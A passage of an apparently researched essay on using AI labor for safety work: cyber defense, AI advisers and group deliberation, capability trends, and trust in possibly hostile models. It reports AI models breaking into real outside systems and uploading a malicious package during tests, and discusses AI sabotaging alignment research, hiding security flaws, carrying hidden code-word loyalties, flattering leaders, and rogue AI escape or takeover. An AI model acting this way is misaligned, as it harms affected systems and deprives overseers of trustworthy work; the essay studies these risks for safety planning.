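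Carlsmith also considers weakening a rogue AI by letting ordinary AI systems compete with it for money and influence, but he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this. Otto and SammyDMartin add that honest systems can compete only in the legal parts of the economy, which leaves theft and blackmail open to the rogue AI. They also suspect that a rogue AI might not need much money to take over.

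### When defense wins and when attack does

Defenders have to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that several imperfect defenses can add up to a good one, but only if an attacker has to get past all of them. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through only 0.8%. Defenses on separate routes don't combine this way. If an attacker could take over the world either by hacking or with a virus, nearly perfect cybersecurity would lead it to choose the virus.

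But defenders can get the best models first, and more computing power to run them. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access for groups such as local governments and small banks. Defenders can also use the law, their own source code and help from other defenders. If the number of flaws is limited, a head start lets defenders fix most of them before attackers get similar models.

There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck found that the duplicates on Anthropic's list had risen from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some of the increase may just reflect better bookkeeping. VulnCheck treats it as a sign of failure, because the findings sat unused until someone else reported them. But the overlap also helps defenders, since patching a flaw that several searchers found independently probably removes one that an attacker would have found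 too. The Firefox results give reason to doubt that the supply of flaws will run out soon. Mythos Preview found hundreds in a browser that an older model had already searched, and a stronger model may do the same.

So far, VulnCheck knows of real attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and it concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. It also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that attackers found but Anthropic did not.

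The evidence that defenders have the advantage is clearest where one organization controls every step. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and send the update to its users. Businesses that used a Claude tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Attackers do better where one group finds the flaw, volunteers fix it and thousands of strangers have to install the patch. They also do better in biology, where suppliers, laboratories, hospitals and the public all have to act.

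Defenders' head start is also temporary. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that they have little time left before attackers use AI on a large scale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* likewise says that cheap models with powerful hacking skills are "around the corner". Anthropic already sells a model of the same class as Mythos to the public, and relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. Early access therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix vulnerabilities and install the patches before attackers have similar models. Anthropic has put $35 million in model credits into a fund for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, but credits don't give maintainers more time.

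Equipping defenders is risky because attackers can use the same skills. In OpenAI's own test, its special security model carried out 95% of requests for advanced hacking techniques, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version. Anyone who took over an approved user's account would gain a powerful hacking tool. OpenAI now requires individual approved users to log in with a physical security key. It also acknowledges that the models themselves could misbehave.

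### How much is defense worth against a rogue AI?

Defense protects people no matter who builds the dangerous system, and it works without anyone's agreement. It is therefore most valuable when restraint has failed, though it also widens the range of AI that people can safely use.

The argument against relying on hardening is that a far superhuman attacker could use methods defenders don't know about. Fixing every flaw that today's models can find may not protect against a flaw that only a much stronger model can find. Such an attacker could look for the weakest defense across hacking, biology and persuasion, and one success might be enough. Karnofsky's limit on hardening applies here too, since the attacker would be stronger than the safe systems and the people behind them.

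How much this objection matters depends on when a rogue AI would attack. Otto and SammyDMartin describe a "blitz", in which an AI that plans about as well as a human but is better at hacking attacks soon after it escapes. They think a misaligned AI might take this gamble if it expected its developers to replace it within months. Good defenses could defeat such an attacker, and a failed attack would also warn the world. In their other scenario, the AI becomes part of the economy, and perhaps the army, and attacks only once people depend on it. Better security would do little against a system that people had already let in. The police would also have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal means.

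Otto and SammyDMartin asked whether defensive AI could reduce the need for international restraint, and concluded that the balance between attack and defense is too uncertain to rely on. They also doubted how much AI safety researchers can add, because cybersecurity and biosecurity are large fields whose own experts will adopt AI anyway where it helps them. That is plausible for banks and software companies, which lose money when someone attacks them. It is less plausible for volunteer software maintainers, or for lamps and stored masks, which mostly benefit people who didn't pay for them.

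## Can AI make institutions more competent?

Governments would probably have to buy most of the lamps and masks that protect against a pandemic. Whether they make such decisions well depends on civilizational competence, a society's general ability to handle hard problems. AI could improve it by advising leaders or helping groups think together.

Better advice would lead governments and companies to notice danger sooner, respond more sensibly, and make fewer large errors. A minister who hears that a new model has escaped from its test environment might ignore the report, ban all AI in a panic, or send inspectors to the company. A good adviser would make the minister more likely to send inspectors.

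AI's advice may be unsound, and leaders may fail to recognize sound advice or to act on it. Suppose AI gives sound advice on 90% of questions, leaders recognize sound advice half the time, and they act on 40% of the sound advice they recognize. They then act on sound advice for only 18% of questions. Raising the 90% to 99% would increase that share to about 20%, while raising the 40% to 80% would double it to 36%.

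### The pandemic example

In a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI advisers whom leaders trusted could have prevented much of the harm from Covid-19 if they had begun advising years before the first case. Experts already knew by then that coronaviruses were dangerous. Shulman puts the economic damage at over $10 trillion. Even a 1% yearly chance of such a loss has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, which is about what he thinks prevention was worth.

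When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down the outbreak because a panic could have ended their careers. An AI adviser would have told them what served the country, and following its advice would have protected them from blame. Advisers to the national leadership would have pieced together the confused reports from lower levels of government and forecast the damage to the ruling party itself.

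The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test was faulty. Shulman thinks an AI adviser could have shown the president how such delays threatened his re-election. It could also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to encounter the virus. He believes these would have brought vaccines months earlier. European governments that haggled over vaccine prices would have learned that each dollar they saved was costing them $10 or $100.

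At most of these points, somebody already had the right answer. The adviser would have helped mainly by getting that answer to someone with power and making it safer to act on. A politician can cite public advice, and looks worse for ignoring it if things go wrong.

### Would the advice be good?

Shulman argues that there must be some skill to learn in judging social questions, even those that nobody can run experiments on, because some people consistently judge them better than others. This answers the possible objection that no amount of intelligence can settle some of these questions without experiments. AI forecasts nearly as well as human experts, which supports his argument, at least for questions that events settle within months.

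Large political and economic questions are harder for models to learn about because there is only one history. A model can train on millions of games of Go or the careers of a million workers, but not on a million world economies. Models also give unreliable advice on much simpler matters. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that the Open Data Institute tested leading models on tens of thousands of questions about public services and found that their answers were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate, and that they often failed to flag gaps in their knowledge.

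The pandemic example also benefits from hindsight. Health authorities had contained two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, so an honest adviser in January 2020 might have put the chance of a global disaster at only 10%. That would still have justified spending up to $1 trillion on a measure certain to prevent it. But in nine out of ten such cases, the disaster would not have come even without the measure, and voters would have seen an expensive false alarm. An adviser can protect a leader from blame only if the public understands that the spending was justified even in those cases. Advice about AI catastrophe would be even harder to defend because there are no past cases to learn from.

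### Can people tell good advice from bad?

High ratings of an adviser don't show that its advice is good or that people will follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the groups.

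Shulman would rather test the way an AI reasons. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as committing to a hypothesis before looking at the data, and check which rules lead to correct answers on questions people can already settle. They would then train an AI to make false claims that still satisfy the rules. If it fails, and an honest AI can satisfy them with true claims, people have some reason to trust the same rules on harder questions. He points to a precedent in science, where some journals now accept studies before the results are in. About half the findings in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat the work, but findings from pre-accepted studies hold up about as often as their statistics imply they should.

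Most voters and ministers could not follow such tests, so Shulman also wants rival groups to run them separately. If left-wing and right-wing teams each train a model to predict events accurately and both models give the same answer, even people who don't understand the details have a reason to believe it. Conservatives already have some reason to want their own model, because research cited in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) found a left-leaning bias in most commercial models.

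Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they learned from the same text, since they may then make the same errors. Shulman thinks the hardest period is early on, when one company or country is far ahead in AI. Its rivals can't yet build a comparable model to check advice from the leader's model, and the leader won't want to hand that model over. Many of the most important decisions about AI may be made in that period.

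### Do leaders want it?

Shulman expects leaders to want good advice because they need results to stay in power. They only need a system that their own people have built or checked, and don't have to persuade the whole public to trust AI. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that an opposition party might ask its AI how to make a pandemic worse for the government. Shulman answered that voters would punish this if they could see who was responsible, and that elections could swing if even 5% of voters took honest AI assessments seriously.

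Some governments have already given AI a formal advisory role. The United Arab Emirates made an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) reports that in September the cabinet approved 32 specialized assistants to analyze policies, assess their effects and make recommendations. These announcements show that leaders there want AI advice, or want to be seen taking it, but they aren't evidence of better decisions.

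Most government AI is used for more routine work. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025 and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many of these uses speed up office work, while others help to process benefits, provide medical care or investigate crimes. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses of generative AI, the kind that could write a policy brief, at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told FedScoop that the overall increase in listed AI uses probably reflects new uses, better reporting and a jump in the number from NASA.

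Institutions that want to use AI still face obstacles. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were at the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the year it covers, so a system may be obsolete by the time they can pay for it. Fewer than 3% of the government's technical job advertisements since 2016 mention AI skills. Civil servants also avoid experiments that their superiors might not defend.

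### Helping groups decide

Institutions make many of their decisions in groups, and AI can help a group without telling it what to decide. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which used an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

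In groups of about five, British participants each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these and wrote private criticisms of the top one, which the system used to write new versions. In all, 5,734 people took part in the experiments.

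The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offering a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative.

The discussions changed some minds too. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves this measure by 40 points, so the average effect was like one person switching in every fifth discussion. Agreement didn't grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The machine's statements also reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and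 36% in the revised ones.

Another 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, used the machine in an online citizens' assembly. Agreement grew by a similar amount. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

The comparison with human mediators somewhat favors the machine, because the mediators were not professionals. In the rounds the human mediators won, groups converged in a similar way, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. A bigger limitation is that the machine can't check facts and the assembly heard no experts, so a group with false beliefs could agree on a statement that repeats them. The philosophical critic Volpe, whose objection appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), doubts that deliberation should aim at consensus. Using AI may also discourage some people from taking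 part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans in which participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, measured whether groups got the right answer. The paper cites the attacks of September 11, 2001, before which different US agencies held separate clues to the plot but never put them together. The experiment gave 138 groups of three a small version of this problem, in which each group had to pick the best of three job candidates. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling their facts.

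In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that did not know the answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator. The facilitator worked equally well whether it addressed the whole group or messaged members privately.

A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, so some of the gain may come from members agreeing more often. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, so most of these facts went unmentioned either way. Members also had an incentive to cooperate, since they earned a bonus for being right together. Rival ministries sometimes withhold information on purpose, and a reminder to share it may not change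 that.

### How AI advice can make decisions worse

An AI adviser that flatters leaders will confirm their mistakes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision and found that the model framed its advice to favor whatever they were already inclined to do. A chief executive eager to release a risky model might hear mostly reasons to release it. Shulman notes that plenty of people prefer news that confirms their views, even though hardly anyone would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them. He worries most about authoritarian governments that use AI to make officials more loyal, because their future leaders would come from those officials and might sincerely believe the propaganda.

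AI can also steer a group without anyone noticing. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make participation more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the result. A shift of that size in a national budget would be worth billions of dollars. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such tools.

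Relying on AI makes such errors harder to catch. As with risk evaluation, a ministry that hands the work to AI may lose the people who could spot its mistakes, and if every ministry uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. US agencies must report how they test and monitor any AI that serves as the main basis for important decisions, but Brookings found some of this information missing for more than 85% of such systems in use.

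Advice may also serve the company that makes the AI. Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a proposal that suits OpenAI. More extremely, a model could have a hidden loyalty, behaving normally until it receives a code word and then working for somebody else. Governments can't find every flaw in ordinary commercial software, and Shulman thinks ruling out a hidden loyalty in an AI would be just as hard today. Outside contractors helped build 72% of the deployed federal systems whose origins Brookings could trace. Comparing advice from several companies' models would help an official expose a bias toward any one company, but it would do much less to expose a bias the models all share, for example against slowing AI development.

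### How high a priority?

Carlsmith objects that general competence affects loss of control too diffusely to be a good target. This objection has some force, since a program that gave every ministry an AI adviser would spend most of its effort on roads, taxes and pensions. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt place tools for collective understanding in one of their three most promising clusters. According to Forethought, good assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-changing events.

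Part of this disagreement is about labels, since Carlsmith counts cautionary advice as restraint and says better public knowledge can improve risk evaluation. He also grants that general competence could matter a good deal if AI has time to change the economy before superintelligence arrives. The remaining dispute is mostly about broad improvements to institutions and depends on how much time there is. Agencies that plan their budgets a year and a half ahead will gain little from AI if the dangerous period lasts only a year. But the few dozen company heads, regulators and ministers who would decide whether to halt a training run could start using an AI adviser within days.

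That favors working on advisers for those few people over trying to improve government as a whole. But safety researchers may not need to build the advisers themselves. Shulman expects companies to develop most of the underlying skill anyway, because an AI that writes software or runs a business also has to predict what will happen. He sees a clearer need for research on detecting hidden loyalties, which governments would need before they could rely on an AI's advice about the company that built it.

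## Do these uses need less capable or less trusted AI than alignment research does?

An AI that advises a CEO on whether to halt a training run needs nearly as much judgment as an AI that does alignment research, and at least as much honesty. An AI that searches code for flaws seems to need less of both. If most protective uses are more like searching code than advising a CEO, people can start them sooner, using weaker models or models whose motives they doubt.

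A use needs less ability than alignment research if a weaker AI can do it well enough to reduce the danger. It needs less trust if people can reasonably use an AI for it even when they think the AI is more likely to be secretly hostile than they could accept for alignment research. Some uses meet only one of these conditions.

People need to trust an AI much less if they can check its work, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest work on some task gains 1 unit of safety, while hostile work that nobody notices loses 20. If people can't check the work, using the AI is worthwhile only if the chance that it is hostile is below 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If they catch 90% of hostile work in time, the expected loss falls from 20 to 2, and the limit rises to 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. In general, the limit is *B*/(*B* + (1 − *c*)*L*), where *B* is the benefit of honest work, *L* is the loss from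 unnoticed hostile work and *c* is the share of hostile work caught, so the limit is also higher for tasks where hostile work would do little damage.

Checking a model's answers also reduces how capable it needs to be. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one success. This helps only if the user can tell which attempts succeeded.

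### Comparing the uses

In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith separates empirical work from conceptual work. People can evaluate empirical work, such as an experiment on whether a training method makes a model more honest, much as they evaluate ordinary science. Conceptual work, such as an argument about what an AI far smarter than people would come to want, is something they evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith is much more optimistic about automating the empirical work, and thinks doing so could then help people automate the conceptual work.

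With alignment research split in this way, rough ratings for the main uses look like this:

| Use | Ability needed | Checking the result | Harm if the AI is secretly hostile | Slow human or physical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment experiments | Machine learning projects of a week or more | Fairly easy, since others can repeat them | High: a dangerous model could look safe | Running experiments |
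| Alignment theory | Judgment of a top expert | Hard, since experts disagree | High, for the same reason | People have to understand the argument |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Available now | Easy for a reported flaw, hard for a withheld one | High: it knows how to break in | Maintainers' reviews; installing patches |
| Forecasting | Available now for events within months | Easy once the event has happened | Moderate: it could distort the few forecasts that matter most | Waiting for the event |
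| Designing treaty monitors | Expert engineering | Fairly easy, since both sides can attack the design | Moderate: it could leave a way to cheat | Making and installing devices |
| Mediating between rivals | Available now for simple deals | Each side can judge its own terms, but not whether a better deal existed | Moderate: it learns secrets and can favor one side | Getting governments to agree |
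| Advising leaders on strategy | Judgment of a top expert | Hard, since history happens only once | High: it could cause or prevent a pause | Political decisions |
| Biological defense | Expert science | Slow, since trials take months | High: it may know how to make a weapon | Trials, factories, installation |
| Military uses | Probably well beyond today's | Fairly easy for a single weapon | Very high: it might seize the weapons | Factories and training |

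Every use is demanding in at least one respect. Finding flaws needs the least ability but could do great harm in hostile hands, while strategic advice is about as demanding as alignment theory. Short-term forecasting and the design of treaty monitors are the most likely to need AI that is both less capable and less trusted, because people can check much of the work and the AI needs little access to anything dangerous. But even this work is only slightly easier to check than alignment experiments.

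### Tasks that a computer can score

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

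The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But METR may have systematically overestimated or underestimated human times, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR tried its harder tasks on more skilled people, which could distort the growth rate.

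We can use the growth rate to convert a difference in ability into months. Suppose one use becomes practical when AI can complete 40-hour tasks, and another when it can complete 160-hour tasks. They are two doublings apart, so the easier use becomes practical about seven months earlier. This figure depends only on the ratio between the two horizons, so it would not change if both were off by the same factor. Seven months is a long time for a company whose lead over its rivals may be less than a year.

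The conversion works only for tasks with answers that a computer can score, and progress elsewhere may be slower. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, a result that anyone can check by timing the script. They used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

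Models do worse when they have to decide what is worth measuring. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

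Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet say how many months models' skill at them lags behind their coding.

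This evidence supports the claim for finding flaws, testing code and making short-term forecasts, but much less for giving advice or deciding which risks to study. It also suggests that AI will become useful for the experimental part of alignment research well before it becomes useful for the conceptual part.

### A separate sweet spot for each use

Carlsmith notes that the sweet spots for these uses may start at different points if the uses need different levels of ability. They could also end at different points, because the ways an AI could cause harm depend partly on its job. An AI treaty inspector that can only give a one-word verdict has fewer ways to gain power than an agent with access to a company's training systems.

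However, giving a model a limited job does not make the company's other uses of it safe. If a model could take over through the developer's training systems, using another copy as a treaty inspector does not protect those systems. So a use that needs less ability than alignment research can start earlier, but it can safely continue longer only if people keep the model away from more dangerous work or train a weaker one for the job.

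### How much safety work might speed up

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has roughly estimated how far safety research would lag behind AI research. In one version he assumes that if AI multiplies the speed of AI research labor by *x*, it multiplies the speed of safety research by *x* to the power 0.6. A threefold speed-up of AI research labor would then speed up safety research 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times, and a fifteenfold speed-up would give 15^0.6 ≈ 5.1. Greenblatt expects the safety research speed-up to average about 3 between those two points.

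Under this assumption, the gap widens as AI improves. At the threefold point, a year's worth of ordinary safety research takes about six months, during which AI researchers do the equivalent of about 19 months of labor. At the fifteenfold point, it takes less than two and a half months, but in that time AI researchers do the equivalent of about 35 months of labor. A developer that waited for the bigger speed-up would get each safety result sooner, but its models might also have changed more by then.

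The exponent is an assumption, not based on measurements of safety teams. Greenblatt chose a number below 1 because safety research is more confused than capabilities research and harder to verify. But he expects extra labor to help safety research relatively more, because computing power limits it less, so the gap in actual progress may be smaller than the gap in labor. The twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic shouldn't be used in the formula, because it describes how fast models improve, while the formula takes labor as its input.

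Uses that are easy to check might have an exponent closer to 1, but many of them depend on slow steps that AI can't speed up. A use can therefore be easier than alignment research at first and still gain less from AI later. Suppose AI accelerates 80% of a protective job as much as it accelerates AI research labor, while the other 20% of the original time goes to waiting for people to approve and install things. With a threefold acceleration, the job goes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/3) ≈ 2.1 times as fast, slightly ahead of safety research at 1.9. With a fifteenfold acceleration, it goes about 3.9 times as fast, behind safety research at 5.1. Further acceleration could never make the job more than 5 times as fast, because the waiting time stays the same.

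Alignment research might also gain a lot from quite limited models. In the discussion of joshc's *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), one commenter guesses that cheap, fast AI could speed up safety work five to ten times if it could do machine learning tasks that take about a week, even if it had no interesting ideas. A 40-hour working week is less than one doubling beyond METR's 27 hours. A critic replies that such tasks would have to make up over 90% of the work, and doubts that they do, arguing that real progress requires a person to understand intelligence deeply. The critic's arithmetic is roughly right, since AI would have to do at least 80% of the work instantly for a fivefold speed-up and at least 90% for a tenfold one.

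They also disagree about what alignment research consists of. The commenter thinks ordinary experiments can substantially improve the odds of handing over to an aligned AI, even without a deep understanding. If so, the most useful alignment research may need little more ability than forecasting or designing monitors, which weakens the case for starting with the other uses. If the critic is right, AI will be capable enough for the other uses long before it can do the most useful alignment research.

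### Doing a task well and getting the result

According to the roadmap, many direct ways of using AI to buy time, including military, cyber and surveillance uses, may become very useful only once AI is substantially more capable than the level at which it triples the speed of AI research labor. At first this seems to conflict with current models' success at finding software flaws.

How capable the AI must be depends on the goal. A model that helps Mozilla fix Firefox makes the browser safer but doesn't give any AI company more time. To buy time, a leading company might need to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, or a government might need to find a project whose owners are using AI to hide it. A stronger opponent requires a more capable AI. An alignment experiment has no opponent unless the AI itself is trying to sabotage it. Military uses also need factories, however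 good the designs are.

Treaty verification partly avoids this problem. According to the roadmap, people can test much of this work by having one team attack what another has built. The two countries also share an interest in a monitor that neither can fool, though each might like to keep a way to cheat. AI could help design such monitors before it could beat a determined opponent.

Scoring and attacks of this kind don't help with strategy or philosophy. The roadmap groups them with AI safety research as hard-to-check work that could delay a handoff, and warns that AI is good at producing philosophy that looks sound but isn't. Deciding whether to spend a six-month lead on safety takes the same kind of judgment as deciding which alignment approach is promising, so AI that can't be trusted with one of these decisions probably can't be trusted with the other.

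For some uses, people can supply the judgment themselves before AI does the detailed work. A security engineer can choose which programs to protect, and a diplomat can decide what a treaty should cover. This is harder for strategic advice because it is mostly judgment.

### Can AI learn from tasks that are easy to check?

If skills learned on easy-to-grade tasks carry over to hard ones, AI will be ready for uses that are easy to check only shortly before it is ready for those that are hard to check. joshc thinks these skills can carry over, and proposes grading an AI on how well it improves its beliefs, for example whether it responds sensibly to evidence and notices important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. The AI might first study how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, and later whether a company should release a model.

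The plan answers a worry that joshc attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people don't know how to do alignment research, an AI trained on their judgments may only repeat their mistakes. joshc replies that graders don't have to know the right answer as long as they can tell when the AI is getting closer to it. Developers could test whether the training works by leaving out all data after 2020 and seeing whether the AI discovers what researchers have found since. The roadmap suggests a similar test of strategic thinking with an AI that knows only what people knew in 2005.

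Critics in the discussion doubt that such tests would be conclusive. An AI that can tell original research from questions with known answers may behave differently on the research. Removing enough of the AI's knowledge to prevent this could make it much less useful. Another critic says the main danger is bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work, such as code that looks right but takes longer to fix than to write from scratch.

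joshc argues that if ability never carries over to complex tasks, the agents aren't yet catastrophically dangerous. This is plausible as far as ability goes, but honesty may not carry over with it. joshc's own example is an AI that knows more than any person about the minimum wage and still tells politicians what their party wants to hear. The plan works only if the AI starts out without serious misalignment and stays that way as its work gets harder, as joshc accepts. Hard-to-check uses would still need the same trust as alignment research.

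### Three objections, applied to three uses

Carlsmith sees three core objections to using AI for AI safety:

- **Evaluation failures:** people can't tell whether the AI is doing the safety work properly.
- **Differential sabotage:** an AI that wants power spoils safety work while doing other work well.
- **Dangerous rogue options:** an AI that is able and empowered enough to help could also disempower humanity.

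He says all three can arise in any application, but in different forms. Evaluation is easiest for short-term forecasts, though not for forecasts of catastrophe. For treaty verification, a rival team can try to fool the monitor, but the team may fail only because it wasn't good enough. In cyber defense, engineers can reproduce each flaw the AI reports, but if it reports none, the code could be safe or the search could have been poor.

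Sabotage makes those gaps more serious, because a hostile AI would do its damage where nobody checks. It could forecast elections accurately but understate the risk from its own successor, or design a good monitor with one hidden weakness. If a program had 100 flaws, it might report 95 and hide five to exploit, and checking the 95 wouldn't reveal the other five. A second searcher that independently finds 80% of flaws would probably find four of those five. But another copy of the same model might hide the same five, so the second searcher should come from a different developer.

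A hostile AI would also have more reason to sabotage some jobs than others. It would have a strong reason to sabotage alignment research, which might expose it or change its goals. A treaty on AI development could threaten it too. More secure banking software would threaten it less, unless it plans to break into banks. People who think sabotage is the biggest danger therefore have some reason to prefer routine cyber defense to alignment research as an early use.

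The third objection supports the opposite conclusion. An AI forecaster needs only information and a way to give its answer, so it can gain power mainly by persuading people. An AI that designs treaty monitors can work on a test bench. But an AI that finds security flaws has much of the skill needed to break into systems, and one that defends systems may also have legitimate access to them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows that this skill can cause harm even when an AI isn't plotting against people. Between July 30 and September 9, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software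 repository. These incidents are separate from the AISI exercise in which the same model used fake accounts.

Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents are poor evidence of sabotage, but they are much better evidence for the third objection. An evaluator who checked only whether a model had completed its task could also have missed the problem, since the harm came from how the model pursued the task.

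The tests required offensive hacking, so they may overstate the danger from an AI that is told only to defend. But a defender on a live network would already have access to real systems, without any misconfiguration. An equally reckless forecaster would produce a bad forecast, which people could compare with others before acting. Cyber defense therefore needs less ability than most alignment research, but it may need just as much trust when the AI has access to live systems. An AI that searches a copy of the code offline needs considerably less trust.

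### Must people solve alignment first?

Some people think AI labor will remain unhelpful, unsafe or both until human researchers make radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 statement of this view by Connor Leahy and colleagues, who reject plans to align AI step by step with AI's help because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They complain that in these plans alignment gets solved partway through, with no explanation of how except that unaligned AI will help.

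MIRI's leaders go further and want to leave alignment to people with enhanced minds, which would probably require a long global pause. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is that whole brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer) would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, even with a huge effort and a great deal of AI labor.

Carlsmith compares two ways to build an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to do it by themselves, or they could first build an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts and have it help with the rest. He argues that such an AI is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people can succeed the first way, they can succeed the second way. The second may also be possible when the first isn't, and it is probably faster.

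This is a good reply to someone who believes that human researchers can solve the whole problem, but not to MIRI's leaders, who think people as they are now can't succeed by either route. It also doesn't show that developers would notice if they had built an untrustworthy researcher by mistake. Carlsmith accepts that enhancement or a long pause may be necessary, and supports careful work on enhancement, including with AI. But he worries that a long pause would be hard to achieve, and thinks people would be foolish to give up on AI's help before trying seriously to get it. If the problem is that hard, automated research could also produce evidence that convinces others to stop.

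The objection is least convincing for work that people can check whatever the AI's motives, such as formal proofs. Engineers can also test a chip monitor by attacking it, without knowing what its designer wanted. The objection is much stronger for strategic advice and for alignment theory that people can't check. Work that people can check would be particularly useful to those who favor a global pause. A pause long enough for human enhancement would need years of reliable monitoring, and AI could help engineers design the monitoring equipment before anyone solves alignment.

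## Which uses do published plans depend on?

A removal test can show which uses of AI a published plan depends on. The test is to imagine the plan without any AI labor in one category and check whether, according to the plan itself, it would still reach its goal. The use is required if the plan would fail without it, and helpful but not required if the plan would still succeed, only more slowly or with a smaller margin for error.

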